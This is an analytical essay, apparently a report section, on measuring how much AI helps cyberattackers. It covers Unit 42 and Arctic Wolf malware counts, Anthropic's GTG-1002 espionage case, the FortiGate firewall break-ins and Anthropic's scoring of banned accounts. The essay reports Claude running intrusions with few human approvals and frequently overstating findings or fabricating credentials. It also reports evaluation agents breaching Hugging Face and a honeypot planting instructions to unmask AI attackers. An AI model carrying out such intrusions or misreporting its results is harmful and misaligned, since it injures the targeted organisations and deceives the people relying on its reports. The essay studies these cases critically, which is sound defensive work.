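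Even these numbers may be too high, because they come from the gang's own website. Check Point Research found that some of the data the gang leaked came from older, politically motivated hacks. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that none of the companies it described from the gang's list had publicly confirmed an attack.

The 3% figure is much less informative as a success rate for AI-assisted attackers. Most people who wrote demonstration code never meant to attack anyone, so their files should not count as failures. If, hypothetically, 300 of the 405 files were demonstrations or tests, the 12 would be 11% of the rest. "Reached" also overstates the attackers' success, since Palo Alto says its products blocked every attempt to get through. Its telemetry covers only organisations that pay for this protection.

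A count of files also doesn't show how far each one spread. One file, a fake recipe application, turned up at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 classifies it as a "Trojanized AI Application" but describes nothing in it that uses AI. Matching by hash can miss attacks, because an attacker who rebuilds the malware for each victim leaves a different hash every time, so a copy on VirusTotal would match none of the copies on victims' machines. If AI makes rebuilding easier, it would lower the measured percentage while attacks increased.

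Unit 42 has no corresponding figure for malware made without AI, but Van Liebergen and colleagues provide a rough one from 2021. They compared a year of malicious files from VirusTotal with records from tens of millions of computers protected by a large security vendor. Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the files had appeared on those computers, depending on how many antivirus engines had to flag a file for it to count as malicious.

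The AI-linked samples reached customers about twice as often as malware in general, but the two sets of files are too different for the comparison to be reliable. The largest Windows malware families in the VirusTotal data were mostly worms and viruses, which generate huge numbers of slightly different files, whereas Unit 42 took some of its files from published research on real attacks. Excluding FunkSec also lowers the AI-linked rate from about 3% to 1% (4 in 397). It appears to be normal for only a very low percentage of files from public collections to reach customers, so the 97% that never did are not evidence that AI-made malware is unusually hard to deploy.

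Public collections also miss a lot of the malware that reaches people. Van Liebergen and colleagues checked one million randomly chosen malicious files that the vendor had detected but their VirusTotal data lacked, and found that VirusTotal had never received 89% of them.

### Arctic Wolf's 22,331 files

Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched several malware repositories from February 2025 to February 2026 for stylistic traces typical of AI-written code and collected 22,331 files. Emoji in Windows batch scripts accounted for 30% of the matches. Other rules matched excessive comments or programs that call a language model while running. Speed played no part in the selection, so this collection could be used to measure how often new versions appear without circular reasoning. Arctic Wolf describes six generations of a password-stealing program called NyxStealer, but gives no dates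 for them. The selection is still biased, because the rules miss AI-written code that someone has tidied up and may match human-written code that contains emoji.

The monthly counts, which measure volume, rose from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March. Arctic Wolf attributes the surge to DeepSeek R1, a cheap Chinese model released on 20 January. But its series begins after the release, so it has no earlier level for comparison, and the low first month may only reflect how the collection started. The count peaked at 2,454 in August and fell to 1,321 by February 2026. Models improved considerably over that year without any lasting rise in the number of files, although Arctic Wolf warns that its counts are incomplete.

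Arctic Wolf also reports that signature-based antivirus software, which looks for known patterns, detected nothing in 39% of the files at the time of collection. The company takes this to mean that much AI-assisted malware is structurally new. Some of it may be, but van Liebergen and colleagues found no detections for 53% of all new files on their first scan at VirusTotal, partly because many of those files were harmless. Harmless files should be rarer in a malware repository, but Arctic Wolf's rules match AI-style code whether or not it does damage, so some of the undetected files may be broken or do nothing malicious. The 39% figure also doesn't really contradict Unit 42's view that AI malware does not evade detection, because Unit 42 also counted tools that watch what a program does. Both companies sell such tools, and Arctic Wolf's blocked most of the samples it tested.

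Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files, about 310, to known targeted attacks, state-backed groups or criminal gangs. Unit 42's 3% measures something different, the share of files that had turned up on a customer's computer. A newcomer's malware could infect thousands of people and still fall outside Arctic Wolf's 1.4%. The remaining files include code that fails as soon as it starts, because the model invented a software library, and working malware by unknown authors. Those authors would include any beginners who could not have written malware without AI, but Arctic Wolf does not estimate how many.

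## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: request rates and the share of work done by AI

Malware samples reveal little about how an attacker worked. An AI company can see much more when attackers use its model, because their requests pass through its servers. In November 2025 Anthropic used records of such requests to describe an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. It said its model, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at a speed that people could not match. Neither the share nor the speed measures uplift, because Anthropic does not estimate what the group would have achieved without AI.

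### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its findings two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The report attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to run several copies of Claude at once against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions", and VentureBeat, a technology news site, puts the number at four.

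People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in where it could and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It waited for a human decision at a few points, such as before attempting a break-in or taking data out of the network. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six of these decisions per hacking campaign. The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source software, and the group's own code connected them to Claude.

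Anthropic estimates that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It doesn't say what it counted as effort, and it could observe only the hackers' use of Claude. Any time they spent building the framework, working by hand with other tools or checking results elsewhere would be missing from its records, so the 80 to 90% attributed to AI may be too high.

### What a high request rate shows

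Anthropic derived its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work partly from the tempo of the requests. It says that the tempo, volume of requests and patterns of activity confirm this share, and that the tempo proves Claude was working autonomously rather than as an interactive assistant. The autonomy claim is well supported, since someone who reads each answer before typing the next instruction can't send several requests a second. Anthropic adds that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that Claude was sifting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

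A request rate doesn't show how much of the work AI did. At several requests a second, nobody was approving each one, but that would be true whether people did 5% of the work or half of it. The rate also depends on how many agents are running. If one agent sends a request every ten seconds, thirty agents together send three a second, although no single break-in is any faster.

Investigators outside an AI company usually can't see the requests, so they have to judge from what the attacker does on the victim's machine. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, tested how much investigators in that position can learn from speed. They put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet and recorded more than eight million interactions over about three months. In their own trials, AI agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. But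 most of the bots that attacked the servers also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed distinguished software from people but not AI from other software. To find the AI, they had to plant instructions that a language model would follow and an ordinary bot would ignore. Only eight attackers stood out as possible AI agents.

Anthropic knew the requests were going to Claude, but it lacked a clear view of what the human operators were doing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) offers a possible way to infer this from timing. It proposes that AI under human direction has a "hybrid tempo", with gaps while the operator waits for results and issues the next command. GTG-1002's activity should have such gaps at each approval point. Their number and length would be better evidence of the human share of the work than the peak request rate, but Anthropic has not published them.

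### A correction by a factor of a thousand

The blog post originally put the peak at "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a dated correction note, but the first figure had already spread. Abdullahi's TechRepublic article *Anthropic* (2025) quoted it that day, while Fortune (2025) quoted the corrected wording. Mike Bell, the founder of a security company, also used the wrong figure in *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, an SC Media column written within a day of the announcement. He asked how the attackers could have paid for so many requests, a question the corrected rate mostly resolves.

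The full report gives the lower figure, "multiple operations per second", so the mistake may have been only in the blog post's summary. The correction reduced the request rate roughly a thousandfold but didn't change the estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. That makes sense because both rates are too fast for a person, so the higher one adds no evidence about whether a person or an AI was acting.

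How long the peak lasted is still unclear from the corrected wording. At three requests a second, 3,000 requests take about 17 minutes. VentureBeat describes the pace as "sustained for hours", but three hours at two requests a second would come to more than 20,000, which is more than Anthropic's "thousands" would usually suggest.

### Months of work in a day or two

VentureBeat also states that campaigns that took three to six months now take 24 to 48 hours. This appears to be the comparison needed to estimate uplift. The speedup would be about 45 times if three months fell to 48 hours, and about 180 times if six months fell to 24 hours.

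Anthropic's report contains neither the claim nor the figure of "10-15 skilled operators" that VentureBeat, citing the report, says a traditional campaign needed. The numbers may come from VentureBeat's interview with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who said, "What took months now takes days." But VentureBeat does not attribute them to Klein, and he doesn't specify in that quote which work used to take months.

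Spies often stay in a network for months to keep collecting information, not because breaking in takes that long. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams for longer operations after the first round of collection. Comparing Claude's part with a whole traditional campaign would therefore leave out work that people still had to do.

### Human minutes and human effort

Anthropic's report gives times for two example tasks. In one, Claude finds a flaw in a target's systems and uses it to break in. In the other, it copies a database and sorts the contents. People review Claude's findings and approve the next step.

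The table shows the human share of total time, calculated first from the low ends of both ranges and then from the high ends. For the first task, the human share at the low ends is 2 / (60 + 2), or 3.2%.

| Task | Claude's time | Human time | Human share, low ends | Human share, high ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4.0% | 5.3% |

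People accounted for about 3 to 5% of the time spent, well below the 10 to 20% of effort that Anthropic reports for the whole campaign. This estimate matches the shortest review with the shortest period of Claude's work and the longest with the longest, which may not be how they occurred. Ten minutes of review for one hour of Claude's work would make the human share 14%, and two minutes for four hours would make it under 1%.

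Time and effort are also different quantities. An hour-long scan by Claude takes more time than a person's one-minute decision about whether to attack a government agency, but it is not necessarily more work. Another way to measure effort is to count steps. Anthropic lists 14 steps for Claude and two for people in the first task, and nine and two in the second. By that count, people did 12.5% and 18% of the work, which falls within Anthropic's range. Anthropic does not say that it counted this way, but the human share of these two tasks can be 4% or 18%, depending on the unit used.

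These percentages don't measure uplift, because they don't depend on how long the work would have taken without AI. Suppose the first task took the group four hours and ten minutes with Claude. The human share is 4% whether a skilled hacker would have needed eight hours by hand (a speed uplift of about 1.9) or two (about 0.5, meaning Claude slowed the work down). *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis of the campaign by the policy institute IAPS, says that people spend "hours or days" on such steps, which is too imprecise to show which case is closer to the truth.

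The group may have cared more about saving its hackers' time than about finishing sooner. In the eight-hour case, ten minutes of review replaces eight hours of work, so each hacker could oversee 48 times as many tasks, even though each task finishes only about twice as fast. Anthropic's figures make a large saving in hackers' time more plausible than a large gain in speed, but the size of that saving still depends on the eight-hour figure, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

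### Work that people would otherwise have done

There is a tempting way to get from the AI share to uplift. If AI takes over a share *s* of work that people used to do by hand, they need only 1 − *s* of their former time, so:

labour uplift = 1 / (1 − s)

A share of 80% gives an uplift of 5, and 90% gives 10. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, came close to this reading in December 2025, when he told Congress that he estimated the group had automated 80 to 90% of "the work that previously required humans to do" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic's report makes a narrower claim about who did the work in this campaign, some of which hackers had automated long before.

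For example, if Claude does 85 of a campaign's 100 units of work and people do the other 15, the formula gives an uplift of 100 / 15, or 6.7. But if ordinary scripts would have handled 60 of Claude's 85 units, people without AI would have had to do only 40 units, and the uplift is 40 / 15, or 2.7.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports a similar objection from many researchers, who compare AI's contribution to that of Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been in use for decades and is useful but hasn't made hackers much more capable. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa sees "advanced automation" and thinks existing frameworks and scripts could have brought similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who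 teaches at Columbia and New York University, agrees that the attacks themselves were trivial but considers it new that AI largely ran the orchestration.

Wilkes's distinction seems right. A scanner can list a company's servers, but someone then has to read the list and decide what to try next. Claude did much of that work, which used to require a trained person. Any large uplift probably comes from automating it, and the size of the uplift depends on how many hours trained people used to spend on it.

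The 90% figure is the share of the work Claude did, not its success rate, so Claude could have done much of that work badly. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, treated the figure as a success rate when he asked Ars Technica why the models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has so much trouble with them.

Anthropic admits that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", such as credentials that did not work, and that it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check all its results carefully. If Claude produces 100 findings in an hour and a person needs three minutes to check each one, the checking takes five hours and the whole job takes six. Doubling Claude's speed would save half an hour. Reviews of two to ten minutes look short for this kind of checking, so some of it may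 have happened where Anthropic couldn't see it.

The success rate was also low, at 10 to 17% of the 30 targets according to Bell, and Ars Technica asks whether traditional methods would have done better. Nobody knows, but a low success rate is compatible with uplift. If the group could have attacked only five organisations by hand and broken into two, its success rate would have been 40%. Breaking into four of 30 with AI would lower that rate to 13% but double the number of victims.

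Outsiders also have little way to check Anthropic's account. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same attackers. Graham told Congress that Anthropic had shared indicators with its partners. The later cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also come from the company's own investigations.

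### The dispute over machine speed

Security companies now warn that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed". Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, replies in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that attackers have done so for decades. He gives the example of SQL Slammer, a worm, which is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In 2003 it doubled its number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry, also a worm, could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a simple "hello".

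The Slammer worm is a strong argument against using tempo to measure AI uplift. Its infections multiplied more than a hundredfold per minute without AI, so ranking attacks by speed would put it far above GTG-1002.

The comparison with worms is less convincing as evidence that AI changed nothing, because a worm repeats the same fixed steps on every machine it reaches. GTG-1002's framework wrote attack code for the flaws it found, worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems, and judged which data was worth taking. The natural comparison is with a human hacker, who is far slower than a worm. IAPS thinks the campaign was the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets outside a laboratory.

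Hutchins accepts that people still carry out many intrusions by hand, but thinks the usual route from a first foothold to control of a whole network varies so little that a simple script could probably follow it. Most attackers have not written one, Hutchins says, because they already succeed often enough. If so, AI may add little to what attackers could have automated anyway. But by this account most of them would have kept working by hand without AI, so the fair baseline is manual work.

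Hutchins also cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike on breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes, after first getting in, to reach another machine or gain greater privileges. The average fell steadily from 2021 and reached 29 minutes in 2025. Since the fall began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Hutchins sees little reason to credit AI with the later decline. A blog post in reply, flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, points out that programmers could already use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in June 2021. I doubt that many criminals were using it to move through networks that year. But a yearly series that starts in 2021 has only two points before ChatGPT, which is too few to project what would have happened without AI.

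The two also disagree about how many attackers use AI. Hutchins calls AI-automated attacks "extremely rare". *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes one from July 2026, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and carried out thousands of actions at machine speed. Those agents were models under evaluation, however, so the breach demonstrates that speed but involved no threat actor who gained from it. flyingpenguin's example is more relevant to uplift. An amateur in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies, according to session logs that the research group OALABS published in June. That is a striking number of victims for a novice, regardless of speed.

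## The 2026 FortiGate break-ins: number of victims for one low-skilled attacker

In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking hacker, or a small group, had used commercial AI services while breaking into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in under six weeks. Amazon thought the attacker was too unskilled to have done this without AI. Comparing an attacker's skill with their results is a way to infer uplift without timing anything. It only works if the results were hard to get, and in 2020 someone broke into similar devices about four times as fast without a chatbot. The attacker's notes are more useful than the number of victims because they record what the attacker tried and failed to do even with AI.

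### Six hundred firewalls in 39 days

FortiGate, made by Fortinet, is a widely used range of firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, counts more than 600 compromised FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, or about 15 a day for 39 days. The attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the whole internet with only a weak password as protection, and did not use any flaw in the devices' software.

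The attacker then went further into some of the victims' networks. AWS found that the attacker had stolen complete password databases from several organisations and had targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often do before encrypting anything. AWS reports no ransomware and doesn't say how many networks the attacker entered.

The figure of 600 is also a count of devices, not organisations. Some of the firewalls were in clusters that each seemed to belong to one large organisation or to a company that runs networks for others. If the average victim had three devices, the attacker reached 200 organisations.

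### The inference from low skill

AWS rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium and says a campaign on this scale would previously have needed "a significantly larger and more skilled team". It concludes that AI made up for the missing people and skill.

RAND could choose novices for its trial, but AWS had to judge the attacker's skill from files on a server that the attacker had left open. Such mistakes often decide which cases become public. The files showed that the attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but when conditions differed from the AI's plan, the attacker could not adapt, build custom attack code or work out why an attempt had failed. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, takes these difficulties as further evidence that the attacker was a novice. AWS also found the attacker's scripts crude. They had pointless comments, failed on unusual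 input, and were written with more attention to formatting than function.

Crude code is weak evidence about the attacker's skill, because AI wrote it. A good programmer in a hurry might have run the same scripts without tidying them up. The attacker's failures are better evidence because, unless AI made the attacker worse, anything they could not do with its help they could not have done alone either.

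There is much less evidence for the claim about a larger team. AWS doesn't name an earlier campaign of this size or say how many people one took. It argues only that the attacker's tools were so numerous and varied that they would normally suggest a well-funded development team. But *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet monitoring company Team Cymru, reports that the attacker's server was running CyberStrikeAI, a free program that connects more than 100 security tools to an AI system, so the attacker had downloaded part of the toolkit. This doesn't account for the custom scripts, and CyberStrikeAI is itself an AI product, so some of its benefit would count as uplift. Still, the size of the toolkit is a poor guide to how many programmers the attacker would have needed without AI.

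The attacker clearly used AI. AWS found AI-written plans and scripts, and evidence of at least two commercial models, one of which helped when the attacker was stuck inside a particular network. But heavy use of AI doesn't show that the attacker needed it. If the attacker would have got into 50 firewalls without AI, the uplift is 12, and if they would have got into 400, it is 1.5. AWS says the campaign would have needed a bigger and more skilled team without AI, which in effect assumes that this attacker would have got into few firewalls alone. Guessing weak passwords takes little skill, though, so a low-skilled attacker might have had many victims anyway.

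### Mass break-ins before chatbots

The closest earlier case is from summer 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. *Pulse Secure VPN Servers Leak* (2020), a case study by the US health department (HHS), describes a list of login details for 913 VPN servers, which let staff connect to a company's network from outside. A hacker apparently compiled the list between 24 June and 8 July, at a rate of about 61 servers a day, roughly four times the FortiGate pace.

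The 2020 hacker probably used a known software flaw that the manufacturer had issued a fix for 14 months earlier. *Hacker leaks passwords for 900+ Pulse Secure VPN enterprise servers* (Paganini, 2020) reports that the flaw was easy to exploit with code that was already public. Such a flaw works on every server that lacks the fix, so each break-in may have been easier than in the FortiGate campaign, where the attacker could guess a password only if the owner had chosen a bad one.

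On the other hand, the FortiGate attacker had far more devices to choose from. At least 3,825 Pulse Secure servers were still vulnerable in January 2020, and the hacker's list was equal to about a quarter of that number. The total for Fortinet devices can be roughly estimated from FortiBleed, a password-stealing campaign that came to light in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *FortiBleed* (2026) reports that the campaign stole passwords for over 86,000 devices, roughly half of all those accessible from the internet. That implies about 170,000 accessible devices, and the FortiGate attacker's 600 would be about 0.35% of them.

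Attackers have infected far more household devices than FortiGates. Mirai, malware from 2016, spread by itself among internet-connected gadgets with default passwords. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in the first 20 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, and over 600,000 by November 2016, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. The later figure is a thousand times the FortiGate total. Antonakakis and April's *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* concludes that "novice malicious techniques" were enough to assemble a network of hijacked devices that threatened even well-defended targets.

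A variant called Satori followed in 2017. IBTimes UK's *Satori botnet* reports that it infected 280,000 internet addresses in 12 hours. The Daily Beast's *Newbie Hacker Fingered for Monster Botnet* says researchers traced it to an amateur who spent time on a forum for untrained hackers. AWS found the same gap between skill and results, but a language model can't explain the gap in Satori's case. Satori's author could start from Mirai's code, which was free online, and had a previously unknown flaw in a Huawei router to exploit. The amateur also may not have worked alone. Krebs on Security (2020) reports that US prosecutors later charged two other men over a conspiracy to build such networks.

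| Case | Devices | Time | Devices per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satori, 2017 | 280,000 addresses | 12 hours | about 23,000 |
| Mirai, 2016 | nearly 65,000 | first 20 hours | about 3,200 |
| Pulse Secure list, 2020 | 913 | 15 days | 2.5 |
| FortiGate campaign, 2026 | over 600 | 39 days | 0.6 |

Mirai and Satori are poor baselines for speed because, like the Slammer worm, they spread by themselves. A home router is also worth much less to a criminal than a company's firewall. The Pulse Secure list is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that breaking into 600 company devices in 39 days was not unusual.

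The 2020 case doesn't show that this attacker could have done it without AI, since nobody knows how skilled the 2020 hacker was. That case also ends with a list of passwords on a forum, whereas the FortiGate attacker went on into victims' networks. AI may well have made more difference inside those networks, where an attacker has to work out what each one contains and what to try next, but a count of firewalls would not measure that difference.

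### Dividing victims by attackers

The FortiGate campaign sounds remarkable mainly because so few people were behind it, so the natural indicator is the number of victims per attacker. The numbers of attackers and victims are both uncertain. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) describes the attackers as a small group "or possibly just one person". One attacker would account for all 600 devices, while five would average 120 each. If each victim was an organisation with three breached devices, five attackers would average 40 victims each.

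Investigators rarely know how many people took part in an attack, but FortiBleed is an exception. The security company SOCRadar obtained the spreadsheet the attackers used to track their targets, and its *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) identifies more than 20 members of the group. Markovic's *FortiBleed is still active, with attackers locking admins out of Fortinet firewalls* (2026) gives the total as 86,644 devices in 194 countries. With 20 members, that is about 4,300 devices each, seven times the FortiGate attacker's total even if that attacker was a single person. FortiBleed can't serve as a no-AI baseline, because the group also invested heavily in AI, and its campaign went on for months.

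An average is also a poor guide to any one member of such a group. The spreadsheet lists administrator access to 243 firewalls for one member, 111 for another, and only nine for the member whom SOCRadar links most closely to AI. AI may still have helped this person, who also built tools and negotiated ransoms, which a count of firewalls doesn't measure.

The number of devices is also a poor measure of harm. *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers encrypted the files of at least 12 organisations, far fewer than the 86,644 devices. Victim counts for other incidents are in different units. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes criminals who used AI, with people approving its actions, to target an estimated 62 organisations.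 That figure can't sensibly be ranked against 600 compromised devices.

The FortiGate attacker may also be far from typical. Team Cymru saw 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026, including the FortiGate attacker's server. Team Cymru gives no victim counts for the other 20. If those had no victims, the average across all 21 would be about 30 devices per address.

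### What the attacker could not do

AWS says that the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks and moved on to easier targets when defences were stronger. It concludes that the attacker's advantage came from efficiency and scale, not from deeper technical skill. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, says in CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* that AI lets less sophisticated attackers "operate at greater scale".

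An invented example shows why the failures matter. Suppose one firewall in five has a weak password, and an attacker without AI tries 500 and gets into the 100 weak ones. AI could raise the total to 600 in two ways:

| Invented figures | Without AI | AI adds scale | AI adds skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls tried | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Weak ones entered | 100 of 100 | 600 of 600 | 200 of 200 |
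| Strong ones entered | 0 of 400 | 0 of 2,400 | 400 of 800 |
| Total victims | 100 | 600 | 600 |

Added scale and added skill both multiply the number of victims by six, but only added skill puts well-defended organisations in danger. The number of victims doesn't show which kind of uplift occurred, because it leaves out failed attempts. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because the target had fixed the flaw, closed a connection the attack needed or was running a version it did not affect. For one victim, the notes describe the main systems as "well-protected". This pattern looks much more like added scale than added skill.

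Some of these failures are weak evidence of low skill. Even an expert could not have used a known flaw against a server that didn't have it. Even a skilled criminal who wants money and has thousands of easy targets has little reason to spend a week on a hard one. Failures are stronger evidence of low skill when the attacker kept trying but could not fix a broken attack or find another way in. AWS describes such failures but doesn't say how often they occurred.

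The notes are also more believable than a victim count that an attacker publishes. FunkSec had an audience to impress and padded its public list with data from older hacks, but the FortiGate attacker kept these notes private and had no obvious reason to invent failures. AI may have written some of the notes, since AWS says the attacker also used it for reporting. Claude overstated its findings in the GTG-1002 campaign, and if the models here tended to do the same, the failures in the notes are more credible than the successes.

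Even these files don't give a success rate. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* (2026) reports that independent researchers found logs on the server with more than 2,500 potential targets in over 100 countries. Nobody has shown that the 600 firewalls came from that list, so dividing 600 by 2,500 to get 24% may not give the real rate. The AI-written plans also included expected success rates and time estimates, but AWS has not published these, so they can't be compared with what happened.

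The failures also show the limit of what the attacker could do with AI in early 2026, but not what they could have done without it. AWS says the models supplied technically accurate commands, which would help someone who knew roughly what they wanted to do but not how to do it. So AI probably gave the attacker some skill as well as scale, enough to carry out routine steps inside a poorly defended network but not to break into a well-defended one.

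## Anthropic's records of banned accounts: uplift judged from what users did

AWS could read the FortiGate attacker's notes only because the attacker had left a server open. AI companies can record what people ask their models to do, so they don't need attackers to make such mistakes. Anthropic has published two large studies based on such records. The first covers 832 banned accounts, and the share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within a year. Better detection, a different mix of users or the scoring method could account for much of that rise. The second is a set of case studies meant to judge uplift directly. It has detailed evidence of what people did with AI, but its baselines are mostly general statements about how much labour such work used to take.

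### What an AI company can see

Unit 42 inferred from the pace of FunkSec's builds that AI had helped, whereas an AI company knows when someone has used its model. It has the user's prompts, the time of each one, the model that answered and the requests that the model refused. It can also find an operation before it has a victim. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes propaganda campaigns it found while the operators were still choosing targets and writing material. It stopped several before they had an audience.

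But these records cover only the company's service. Several people in the September report also used other models, including ones on their own machines, which no AI company can monitor. Users may take a request that Claude refuses to a competitor's model, and one platform for life-science researchers rerouted refused requests automatically. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini. Even so, if someone divides a job among three companies' models, each company has only part of the record.

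Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. A fake-news operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, while one account used for virus research belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Attackers who steal a company's access key appear in the records as that company.

The biggest gap in these records is usually the outcome. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence campaign once the campaign goes live, and in other cases it has only the attackers' claims about what they achieved. Intruders at an energy company claimed they could remotely control customers' car chargers. A firm selling fake engagement in Malaysia had a dashboard with figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify. Security companies can sometimes see more of what happens next. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes an operator whose AI agents turned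 "weeks of manual iteration" into days, and Sophos linked the same operator to later ransomware and data theft.

### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose records had enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the accounts are not a random sample of the bans. They summarised each account's activity and then extracted the techniques from the summaries, which gave 13,873 observations.

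Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives that user a score above zero, which is sensible for deciding whom to investigate. Guru and colleagues say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

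It also makes the score a poor measure of uplift. Suppose a state-backed group gets 30 points for threat, 5 for the model's contribution and 25 for impact, while a beginner gets 10, 35 and 15. Both score 60, although the model helped the beginner far more. Even the points for the model's contribution don't really measure uplift, because they reflect how much the model helped but not what the user could have done without it.

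The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second six months. If the two groups were about the same size, chance would typically produce a difference of only a few percentage points, so the rise is not just noise. Guru and colleagues take it as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. They also say the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a percentage of selected accounts cannot show that.

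### Why the share of higher-risk accounts rose

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the higher-risk share of banned accounts. Suppose 600 low-risk and 600 higher-risk accounts are active in each half of the year. Anthropic catches 200 low-risk accounts in both halves, but catches 100 higher-risk accounts in the first and 250 in the second. The higher-risk share of banned accounts then rises from 33% to 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed. For detection to explain the whole rise, the chance of catching a higher-risk account has to grow about 2.5-fold relative to the chance of catching a low-risk one. That would be a large improvement in six months, so detection is more likely to explain part of the rise than all of it.

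The mix of users may have changed too. Because a ban ends a user's record, the study mostly compares different people in the two periods. If experienced criminals took up Claude later than hobbyists did, the average risk would rise even if AI hadn't improved anyone's abilities. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skilled users were running live operations in the second half, which counts against this explanation, but they had to judge skill from records in which an AI did much of the work.

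A shift from chatbots to agents is a less likely cause. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, but accounts that used only chat, only coding agents or only the API had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

The scoring could also have changed over time, because it relies partly on Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful requests. If the filters got better at recognising dangerous work, an account from February 2026 would score higher than one that did the same things in April 2025.

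Dividing the scores into categories can also make a modest change look large. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about 6 points is enough to increase the share above the medium-risk line from 33.5% to 56.1%. That rise could come from slightly more capable attackers, more capable models, or slightly more generous scoring.

### From getting in to working inside

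The study also found that users were applying AI to later stages of attacks. Between the two halves, the use of AI for account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and tool development by 12%. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle". The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median account used 16 techniques in both periods. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, presents the shift as a main finding without that qualification.

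Most of these people were still using AI to prepare. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to write malware and only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network). Those 54 scored 10.5 points higher than the rest on average, and Guru and colleagues treat lateral movement as the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Part of that link comes from the scoring itself, because the techniques that attackers use inside a network carry the most weight. To check whether their ratings of technical skill were driving the results, the researchers removed that component and found that the ranking barely changed, but this doesn't test the effect of the weights given to techniques.

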